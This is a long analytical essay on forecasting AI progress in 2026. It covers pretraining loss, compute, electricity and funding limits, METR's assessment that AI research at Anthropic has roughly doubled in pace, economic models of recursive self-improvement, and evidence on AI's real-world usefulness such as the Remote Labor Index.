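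A boost from reinforcement learning may be temporary. If a developer spends 1% as much computation on it as on pretraining, and increases that tenfold a year while pretraining stays level, the two will be equal within two years. From then on, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the whole budget. A reader commenting on *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, when GPT-5 was among the newest models, argued that developers had nearly reached this point, and that if the boost ended soon, it would bring the long-term trend forward by less than a year in total. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months in November 2026 suggests that the boost lasted longer than that, or that something else replaced it.

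In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's rate of progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Both companies may have made the same transition to large-scale reinforcement learning, with Anthropic a year later. Anyone who counts these as two accelerations of the whole field and expects a third may be counting the same transition twice.

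Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much growth would remain if pretraining stopped improving. The estimate uses 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, all with weights anyone can download. Among models with equally good pretraining, the Epoch index rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% (confidence interval 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. This suggests that a stall in pretraining alone would roughly halve the pace, though Ivanov is unsure whether the result carries over to the leading companies' closed models.

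Longer answers have a different weakness, which is that they cost money every time the model runs. A reader of Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* suggested checking whether the cost of running models on METR's tasks doubles faster than the time horizon does. If a task that takes people twice as long costs twice as much to run, the model stays as cheap relative to a person as before. If it costs four times as much, a person eventually becomes cheaper, and the model's gain shows up in tests but isn't economical to use. Redwood's own view is that most recent progress probably doesn't depend on unsustainable increases in this cost.

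### Pretraining loss

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate a base model's pretraining loss on unseen text. Each piece of text (a "token") is scored by the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the loss is the average of these scores. A model that gave two correct tokens probabilities of 50% and 25% would score 0.69 and 1.39, for an average loss of 1.04. This average is also called log-perplexity. Perplexity is e^1.04, or about 2.8, which means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens.

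Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks this number is central to progress. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most other techniques make use of intelligence that comes from training a model to predict, or equivalently compress, a very large body of data.

Scaling laws, which researchers fit to many training runs, describe how loss falls as effective compute C grows. A simple version is:

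loss = E + k / C^a

E is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. With a = 0.05, chosen for illustration, each tenfold increase in C cuts the removable part of the loss by 11%. If that part starts at 1.00, it falls to 0.89, then 0.79, then 0.71. Each tenfold increase lowers loss by less than the one before, so loss should fall more and more slowly if effective compute grows exponentially at a steady rate.

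On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 base models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to these results. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. A model that typically gave the right token a 50% probability would reach 51% after a year at the old rate and 58% after a year at the new one. METR estimates that the speed-up is between four and ten times, depending on how it fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

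If the scaling law holds, loss can fall seven times as fast only if effective compute doubles about seven times as often. If a company's effective compute had been doubling every year, it would now have to grow about 128-fold a year. Nobody can keep that up for long with ordinary investment, so either something very unusual has happened to OpenAI's algorithms or the recent fall in loss includes a backlog.

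gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues for the backlog. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model of around March 2026, codenamed Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then have fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research together, and made several quick increases in scale with chips it already had. gw calls this the null hypothesis to beat, without claiming that it is certainly true. It fits the earlier record well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.

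Averaged over the whole record, OpenAI's loss fell by roughly 0.045 a year, about twice the old rate and less than a third of the new one. If gw is right, the next few models should bring the rate back towards that average, but if OpenAI has found a lasting source of faster progress, the faster decline should continue through 2027. Pachocki thinks AI could conceivably bring a burst of pretraining advances as soon as that year.

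Anthropic's curve gives some support to both explanations. Its loss kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. METR thinks this partly explains why OpenAI's break looks sharper, as one would expect if OpenAI had a backlog. But Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, and a backlog at OpenAI can't explain that. The companies used different test data, so their curves can't be compared point by point.

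Measurement problems may exaggerate the break too. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI did not correct for the new way of cutting text into tokens that it introduced with GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected switch would hide some earlier progress. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artifact, and OpenAI admits that it had little test data. Recent models may also train on more code, which would lower their loss on code in particular. This is less of a concern because Ivanov's estimate hardly changed when he measured loss on web text instead.

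Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own capability index shows a break at that time, although one might expect the Epoch index to bend if models suddenly became much better at predicting text. In a note of 5 December 2026, three METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use additional output. A model that uses a long chain of reasoning well can score higher even if its base model has barely improved, and both indexes let models write at length. Techkoll reports that METR presents this as a hypothesis and reviewed the note less thoroughly than its research reports.

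Capability can also rise while loss barely changes. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan likewise says that large-scale reinforcement learning raised ability a great deal while hardly changing loss. So OpenAI's record is strong evidence that pretraining can still improve, but it doesn't show that AI as a whole is advancing seven times faster. The lower loss may become useful later, even though the index is flat. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) points out that lowering loss further may bring abilities that earlier models did not have, and that nobody can predict all of these by extrapolating from weaker models.

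### Data, electricity, chips and money

Running out of good text would hurt algorithmic efficiency most. In Patel and Han's experiment, better data supplied about two-thirds of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Removing that share from a sixfold yearly gain would leave a little under twofold. This is close to a worst case, since small models benefit unusually from careful filtering and large ones can tolerate a lot of mediocre text. Developers also train on text that models write and on tasks that a program can check. Patel and Han did not test whether such synthetic data can replace new human writing, but they see no particular reason to think it can't. If companies keep publishing pretraining loss, a shortage would show up within one or two model generations as a flattening of the loss curve, the opposite of what OpenAI's curve currently shows.

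Electricity is a slower and more predictable limit. The comment on *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* predicted that the first one-gigawatt campuses for a single AI company, such as OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, would be finished in 2026. A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. If computation grows fourfold a year and chips do 40% more work per unit of energy each year (both assumed), power demand would rise from one gigawatt in 2026 to about eight in 2028 and 23 in 2029. Local politics could limit growth sooner. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that candidates in the 2026 midterm elections campaigned on utility bills that they blamed on data centres.

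But a single training run needs little of this electricity. Suppose a one-gigawatt campus holds 400,000 chips and each does a useful 10^15 operations a second. The campus could perform 10^26 operations, more than it took to train most of the 2026 Claude models, in about three days. Electricity will therefore probably limit experiments and service to customers before it stops anyone from training a stronger model. If it cut the growth of computation from fourfold to twofold a year, models would become able to do year-long tasks about six months later. Outsiders could see the slowdown coming a year or more ahead, because power plants and grid connections are slow to build and hard to hide.

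A shortage of chips can limit computing capacity more than a shortage of electricity, as it does in China. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. China has abundant energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. An ordinary chip shortage would affect the leading American companies much as an electricity shortage would. A war or disaster that stopped production in Taiwan, where most of the best AI chips are made, would be far worse. Existing chips would keep running, but computing capacity would almost stop growing, and AI that can do year-long tasks would arrive between 17 and 42 months late. Missed chip deliveries would become public within a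 quarter.

Export controls affect who can build frontier AI more than how fast it advances. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, including data centres outside China. According to unnamed sources in a Business Times article (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, November 2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to such data centres entirely. One or two release cycles should show whether that is right. The best public models are American, so even a severe effect on Moonshot would do little to delay the first dangerous system.

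A funding shortage could slow every trend at once, since money pays for researchers and experiments as well as chips. On 5 November 2026 the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record. Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (November 2026) that investors were worried about financing and about the returns on AI spending. Chip shares did worse, and their main index lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Lower share prices make it harder to raise money, but existing data centres can keep running, and companies will finish many of those under construction. The first sign of trouble would be lower spending plans in the quarterly reports of early 2027, and growth in computation would probably slow a year or two after that. A lasting freeze would delay AI that can do year-long tasks by at least 17 months, and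 by more if companies also cut research.

### Whether the bend would come in time

Growth that depends on exponentially rising spending must eventually slow. If the cost of training the best model tripled every year, a run that cost $1 billion today would cost $243 billion in five years and about $2.2 trillion in seven. No company could pay that, and no government has ever spent so much on a research project. Extending the trend for a decade without asking who would pay is therefore a serious mistake. More efficient algorithms don't fully solve the problem, because researchers need computation to find them. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

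Supporters of short timelines can accept nearly all of this. They reply that algorithmic gains need much less new spending than larger training runs do, so progress would slow but not end if budgets stopped growing. Their case also requires growth to continue only briefly. From 27 hours, the horizon needs 2.6 more doublings to reach a working month. That would take 17 months even if training computation stopped growing immediately, provided efficiency kept growing sixfold a year.

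This is a good reply to the claim that growth must end soon, but it depends heavily on the sixfold figure. If efficiency grew only 1.9-fold a year in a freeze, as it did in Patel and Han's small models, the horizon would double about every 18 months and not reach a working year until about 2036. Outsiders can't tell which rate is more accurate, because the answer depends on how well the companies' newest algorithms work at last year's scale. The companies could test this and publish the result, as Davidson urges.

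## Estimating how much AI speeds up AI research

The projections so far assume that algorithmic efficiency grows at a steady rate. But AI now helps researchers find better algorithms. If a better model makes researchers faster, they will finish the next model sooner, and that one will make them faster still. This loop is recursive self-improvement, the modern form of Good's argument, and it can begin long before AI replaces any researchers.

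Predictions of superintelligence soon after 2027 rely on AI speeding up AI research, though predictions of month-long software tasks in 2027 hardly do, because compounding moves distant dates much more than near ones. At a constant doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon grows from 27 hours to a working year in 22 months. That would take 17 months if each doubling took 10% less time than the last, and 29 months if each took 10% more. The next ten doublings would then take one year if doublings kept getting faster at that rate, and almost nine years if they kept getting slower.

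### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best public evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free tokens.

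Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Much of the published case for this relies on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Analysis | Speed since October 2025, relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's main AECI estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
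| Other ways of analysing the AECI | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

An estimate of 1.9 means that Anthropic made nearly as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. The lower end of the interval is well above 1, but the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the wider range comes from different assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, and that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. The wider range is therefore a better guide to the uncertainty in the estimate.

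METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, in which case part of the later rise doesn't reflect real improvement. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the comparison with other developers is misleading.

Unreleased models make a lasting change in the trend more plausible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, a model family larger than Anthropic's earlier ones, with the same pace before and after. The newer internal models are hard to reconcile with that explanation. There could also be both a jump and a faster pace. When dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, refitted METR's graph with a jump at Mythos, the slope afterwards was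 1.63 times the earlier one. The distinction matters for forecasts because moving to a larger model raises the score once, while a steeper slope keeps raising it.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

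Readers can't check the 80%. METR says Anthropic used its right to redact non-public information to remove a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers go faster. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) adds that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. METR's independence is a reason to take its judgment seriously, but the part most relevant to the loop has the least published support.

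Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to AI research, provided that automation plausibly explains the increase. In its filing for the share sale, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

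In August the public version of Anthropic's Risk Report put the factor below two. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company was less confident of this than before, because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate of just under two, which the company thought more likely too high than too low, but also called a factor above two plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. A rule that depends on a factor of two is hard to apply when reasonable estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9. A legislator who wants a similar trigger would need to specify the measure, who calculates it, and what happens when the range of estimates includes the threshold.

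### From a doubled pace to a tenfold labour uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more, because their labour is only one of several inputs. The labour uplift is how many times faster they would have to work, without AI, to get as much done as they do now. Cotra estimates this uplift from the doubled pace in three steps.

1. **From overall progress to algorithms.** Progress comes partly from larger training runs. If these keep growing at their old rate and algorithms supply a share s of normal progress, algorithms must improve 1 + 1/s times as fast to double the total. That is 2.5 times if s is two-thirds and 3 times if it is a half. Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3, because the speed-up is uncertain and AI may not have caused all of it.
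2. **From algorithms to labour.** Researchers also need compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the rate of algorithmic progress is proportional to labour^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5, a form that economists call Cobb-Douglas. If experiment compute stays on its old trend, labour has to rise by the square of 2 to 3, which is 4 to 9.
3. **From the first months to today.** Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need more and more labour to keep up the new pace. Cotra guesses that this raises the necessary uplift to about 10, and says that it could be substantially more or less.

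The third step is the least definite, but an invented example illustrates it. Suppose a year of fast progress has made algorithms twice as efficient as the old trend would have, and that each further improvement therefore needs 25% more research effort. Labour then has to be higher by a factor of 1.25², or about 1.56. A 2.5-fold speed-up in algorithms would then require a labour uplift of about 9.8 instead of 6.25.

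Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to a company whose staff live through ten days for every day outside. This is more than giving each researcher a team of ten, because ten people must divide the work and keep one another informed, so they rarely do ten times as much. A tenfold uplift is a very strong claim, and small changes to the second step weaken or strengthen it a great deal. The table shows the uplift for different weights on labour, before allowing for harder ideas.

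| Weight on labour | Algorithms improve 2 times as fast | 2.5 times | 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| 0.55 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 (Cotra) | 4 | 6.3 | 9 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 21 | 39 |

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a weight on labour of 0.55, though it considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, and assumes that algorithms supply two-thirds of progress. On those assumptions, doubling the overall pace takes an uplift of about 5.3. Redwood thinks the AI Futures Project's model would require about 8. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it had observed, which was about 4 in a staff survey. An uplift of 40 implies a weight on labour of only 0.25 to 0.3. Redwood is very sceptical of that figure and asks Anthropic to publish its model.

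The result depends almost as much on the starting figure as on the weight. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration and algorithms supply two-thirds of progress, then under Cotra's square rule METR's estimate of 1.4 implies a labour uplift of 2.2, and its upper limit of 2.8 implies an uplift of 10. These calculations can show how much labour uplift a doubled pace would require, but not whether the pace has doubled.

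### What researchers report about their own speed

Cotra notes that a tenfold uplift is surprisingly close to the estimate from Anthropic's staff, who say internal models speed up their work about 12 times. The staff estimate comes from informal emoji polls on the company's messaging system. METR treated it as very loose evidence, and there are good historical reasons for that caution.

In a trial in the first half of 2025, METR had experienced open-source developers do some tasks with AI tools and some without, chosen at random. According to METR's summary on the website of the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, the developers took 19% longer with AI. They had expected to take 24% less time, and even afterwards they believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

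That trial is weak evidence about today's models, but it shows how badly people can misjudge their own speed. The developers overestimated theirs by a factor of about 1.5. An error of that size would reduce a reported uplift from 12 to 8, so it can't alone account for the Anthropic poll results. Part of the 2025 error also came from the developers' inexperience with AI, which Anthropic's staff don't share.

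METR started a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues concluded in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the trial's data were unreliable, mainly because many more developers had declined to take part if it meant working without AI. Those who expected AI to help them most were staying away, which probably made the measured speed-up too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and could not reliably time developers who ran several agents at once. The refusals suggest that developers value AI far more than they did in early 2025, but don't show how much faster it makes them.

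Since controlled trials are no longer practical for heavy users, most of the 2026 dispute has been about surveys and indirect measures. In a May review of Anthropic's February Risk Report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The fourfold figure came from another staff survey, in March 2026. Redwood Research complained that nobody outside knew what the question had been, and listed several things that "4 times as productive" could mean:

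- The company would be equally happy with staff who worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings, and had no AI. This is the labour uplift in Cotra's calculation.
- The company would be equally happy with four times as many staff and no AI, which is worth much less.
- Last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI.

The last meaning probably comes to mind most easily, but it exaggerates the benefit. Suppose a researcher normally writes one important program a week. With AI, the researcher finishes that program in half a week and spends the other half making dashboards that would have taken three weeks by hand. Without AI, the same work would have taken four weeks, but the researcher would never have made the dashboards. If they are of little use, the true uplift may be only a little over 1.

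Redwood's own guess was an uplift of about 1.55, and it said that a true fourfold uplift would cut the median wait for an automated coder from four years to about 1.3 years. Both sides would therefore change their forecasts if they could measure the uplift.

One indirect measure is how much code people produce. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate by how much, though some colleagues disagree with his analysis. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, the labour uplift is 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

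Kwa gets an uplift close to 2.8 whether or not code can substitute for other research work. If it can't, researchers will move their time away from coding. To have still produced eight times as much code, they must have been coding enormously faster with AI, which also freed a lot of time for other work. If code can substitute, they will spend nearly all their time coding, so a more modest speed-up would produce the same amount. The uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI helps less with the most important code.

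The eightfold figure is the weak point, because some of the increase may be padding. Developers in the 2025 trial wrote more lines when they could use AI, roughly 1.83 times as many by the central estimate. If Anthropic's code is padded to the same degree, the real increase is about 4.4-fold and the uplift is close to 2. Kwa's central estimate of 2.5 allows for some padding. But if AI also speeds up the rest of the work by 1.3 times, the basic estimate rises from 2.8 to 3.2.

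Kwa also gives earlier figures for code per person. Combining them with Redwood's weights yields a rough estimate of how AI's contribution to the overall pace might have grown.

| Quarter | Code per person, relative to 2021–2024 | Implied labour uplift | Implied pace of overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 2.5 times | 1.6 | 1.2 times |
| Q1 2026 | 5.8 times | 2.4 | 1.4 times |
| Q2 2026 | 8 times | 2.8 | 1.5 times |

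All of these are well below METR's estimate of 1.9 for the whole period since October 2025. The gap is largest at the start, which fits METR's view that other factors were important in late 2025. By October 2026, AI's contribution would have to be larger than in the table. If AI caused 80% of a doubling, Redwood's weights imply an uplift of about 4, or about 6 with the same invented allowance for harder ideas. Growth from 2.8 to between 4 and 6 within a few months is easy to believe, given how fast the figures were rising. A jump to 10 or 12 is possible, but an emoji poll is not enough evidence for it.

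Even forecasters who expected AI to help only a little have had to revise their views. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood analysis, had expected AI to make overall progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026. Even METR's low figure of 1.4 is slightly above that range when counting only the 80% of the increase that is due to AI.

### When the loop speeds up and when it fizzles out

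A large uplift doesn't guarantee that progress will keep accelerating, because researchers who work faster also reach the hard problems sooner. Progress keeps accelerating only if AI improves quickly enough to compensate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) adapts economists' standard model of this process to AI.

Let A be algorithmic efficiency. Improving A affects the discovery of further improvements in two ways. It changes how hard they are to find, usually for the worse relative to what researchers have already achieved. It also makes AI more capable, and more capable AI finds improvements faster. Each effect has an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues add them up:

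total feedback = (A → new improvements) + (A → AI ability) × (AI ability → new improvements)

If the total is above 1, the growth rate of A rises even if the company hires nobody and buys no chips, because each time A doubles, researchers add more than twice as much efficiency per year as before. If the total is exactly 1, they add exactly twice as much, so A keeps growing by the same percentage, which is ordinary exponential growth. If the total is below 1, they add less than twice as much, and the growth rate falls toward zero. With a total of 0.9, ten doublings of A would halve the growth rate, and with a total of 1.1 they would double it.

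In industries from farming to semiconductors, the first term alone is well below 1, so steady growth has required ever more researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates by Erdil and colleagues and by Eth and Davidson that suggest the same for software and AI algorithms if AI's own contribution is left out. On this model, even full automation of AI research might not produce an intelligence explosion, because ideas could get harder to find faster than the AI gets better at finding them. Good, by contrast, wrote that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" produce one.

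Cunningham and colleagues express the condition in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The loop sustains itself if each extra point raises research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents appeared. Productivity doubles about every eight points at 9% a point, and about every five at 15%.

The 9% estimate relies on the uplift that AI engineers report, so it has the weaknesses of self-reports. If engineers exaggerate, the loop is further from the threshold than the estimate implies. But Cunningham and colleagues find ample evidence that the return has been rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. An up-to-date estimate of this return would help forecasters more than another survey of how fast people feel they are working.

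METR's doubled pace does not show that Anthropic has crossed this threshold, because the threshold is defined with people and computing power held fixed, and Anthropic is adding both. AI could also double the pace of research once and then improve too slowly to offset the harder problems, and after a year the graph would look much as it does now. Distinguishing a one-time doubling from a sustained acceleration would require watching whether the pace keeps rising. Cotra's headline extrapolation, which puts superintelligence within a year, assumes that the pace will keep rising.

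### Whether experiments would hold it back

The main objection to predictions of a runaway loop is that labour can't replace experiments. A researcher who thinks ten times as fast still has to wait for a training run to finish, and can't run ten times as many if the chips are all in use. Small experiments can't always substitute for large ones, because the benefits of some algorithms appear only at large scale.

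Cotra's formula plays this problem down, because it lets enough extra labour make up for any shortage of compute. A more general formula, which economists call CES, adds a number σ for how easily one input replaces the other:

research output = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × experiment compute^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ = 1, the formula becomes Cotra's version. When σ is below 1, output has a ceiling, however much labour is added. The table assumes that algorithms account for two-thirds of normal progress and that compute stays on its old trend.

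| σ | Highest possible pace of overall progress | Labour uplift needed to double the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 times | Impossible |
| 0.7 | 3.7 times | 12 |
| 1 | No ceiling | 6.3 |
| 2 | No ceiling | 4.7 |

The measurements at Anthropic already test the strongest form of the objection. If AI caused 80% of an acceleration to 1.9 times the old pace, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times, which is the most that σ = 0.5 allows. If so, labour and compute probably substitute for each other more easily than σ = 0.5 implies. But this conclusion depends on METR's main estimate, and a speed-up of 1.4 times would be compatible with every row of the table.

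If σ is 0.7, AI could double the pace of progress and researchers could honestly report a twelvefold uplift, but progress would never exceed 3.7 times its old pace. Today's evidence can't distinguish this case from a loop with no ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues cite Whitfill and Wu (2025) on the risk that compute becomes a bottleneck if the two inputs are strong complements, and how strongly they complement each other is probably the most important number in the dispute.

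People who expect rapid acceleration reply that the ceiling will rise. Kwa notes that compute is tripling every year. With Redwood's weights, that alone multiplies the effective input to research by about 1.6 each year. Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, and agents can stop a failing run before it wastes much time. These are good reasons to doubt that the ceiling is fixed, but they depend partly on companies continuing to buy chips, so money and electricity still partly limit the loop.

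*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is relevant evidence because METR saw the internal data, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. The finding also covers only a year, and a constraint such as σ = 0.7 would bind gradually.

AI may also do some parts of research badly. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and judge which results to pursue, and OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its figures for code and experiments. According to the company's November figures, reported in Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run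 checks* (2026), agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help, and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs models. Top researchers' agents used up to $23,000 of compute a day, and at that level AI labour competes with experiments for the same chips.

If a company's AI can do four-fifths of the work instantly, but people take as long as ever to do the remaining fifth, the whole job is at most five times as fast. As AI learns more tasks, the ones it still can't do limit the pace, so the eventual speed-up depends heavily on the tasks it learns last.

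The loop could also be strong but narrow. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the abilities AI needs to improve algorithms from the broader ones that other work requires. AI might quickly get better at optimising well-specified research problems, which would raise the AECI, while improving much more slowly at medicine, management or law. METR's assessment can't rule this out, because it measured progress on well-specified tasks.

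## Testing the trend against work outside the laboratory

Most paid work is much less well specified than the tasks METR used to judge Anthropic's progress. Clients leave things out of the brief, colleagues hold some of the necessary information, and no program can score the result. The strongest sceptical argument about capability is that AI's test scores rise faster than its usefulness in this kind of work. If so, models could keep topping benchmarks while hospitals, courts and offices change little.

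### AI as a normal technology

The best-known version of this case is *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), by two computer scientists. They put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades, at the pace people and institutions change. They also separate three stages that forecasts tend to run together, which Narayanan illustrates in slides of the same title. Invention produces a method, such as the language model. Innovation turns the method into a product, such as an AI code editor. Diffusion spreads the product, first to individuals who build simple apps with it and later to people who adapt what they do around it.

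Each stage has a different bottleneck. Invention slows when the next improvement depends on knowledge that nobody has written down, such as how patients respond to a new drug, which AI can get only from real-world trials. Products have to be reliable as well as capable. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Diffusion depends on how fast people can reorganise. Electric power took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity figures because factory owners had to redesign their factories, not just replace the steam engine. Inventing better models ten times as fast would do little to shorten the other two stages.

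In a May 2025 essay, *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. Their July essay, *Could AI slow science?*, described what they call the "production-progress paradox", in which scientists publish far more papers without making proportionally more progress. AI could widen that gap by making papers easier to write. Similarly, when AI companies count how much code their staff merge, the count may rise without a matching rise in progress.

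One reply, *AI is not normal technology*, accepts that the impacts may arrive gradually at first, but argues that it does not follow that AI is like earlier technologies. That seems right, because a technology that later took off would also start slowly. The evidence from factories and hospitals is a good guide to how long a whole economy takes to change, but a much weaker guide to how capable the best model will be in two years.

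### The hardest tasks set the pace

Economists add that the tasks AI still can't do would hold back other jobs, as they do AI research, even if every organisation adopted AI tomorrow. Suppose AI speeds up a share f of a job by a factor s, with f measured by the time that part used to take, and the rest takes as long as before. Then:

speed-up of the whole job = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

If AI speeds up nine hours of a ten-hour job by a factor of ten, those nine hours shrink to 54 minutes. The other hour is unchanged, so the job takes 1 hour 54 minutes. That is about five times faster overall, and the part AI can't do takes up more than half of the new total.

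| Share of the job that AI speeds up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

In the top row, a tenfold improvement in the AI barely speeds up the job. Scores on a benchmark that covers only the tasks AI already does well can therefore keep rising with little effect on the job. For most people, f is also far below 90%. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judges Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but notes that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most actual jobs.

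But the right-hand columns give sceptics reason to worry. When AI already does its share of a job 100 times faster, raising that share from 90% to 99% increases the speedup for the whole job from about 9 times to about 50 times. AI's usefulness can therefore lag behind its scores for years, then catch up quickly once it learns the last few tasks.

### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests how often AI can do a whole job, using finished work bought from freelancers. Each of its 240 projects includes the original brief, the input files and the professional's result. The projects cover 23 kinds of work, including architecture, animation and data analysis. The median time to complete a project was 11.5 hours and the median price was $200, while the means were 29 hours and $633. An AI agent gets the brief and the files, and three human evaluators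 decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, successfully completed 2.5% of the projects. It would have earned $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, so the projects it completed were cheaper than average. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the agents' results and missing parts in 36%. Some videos ran for eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes.

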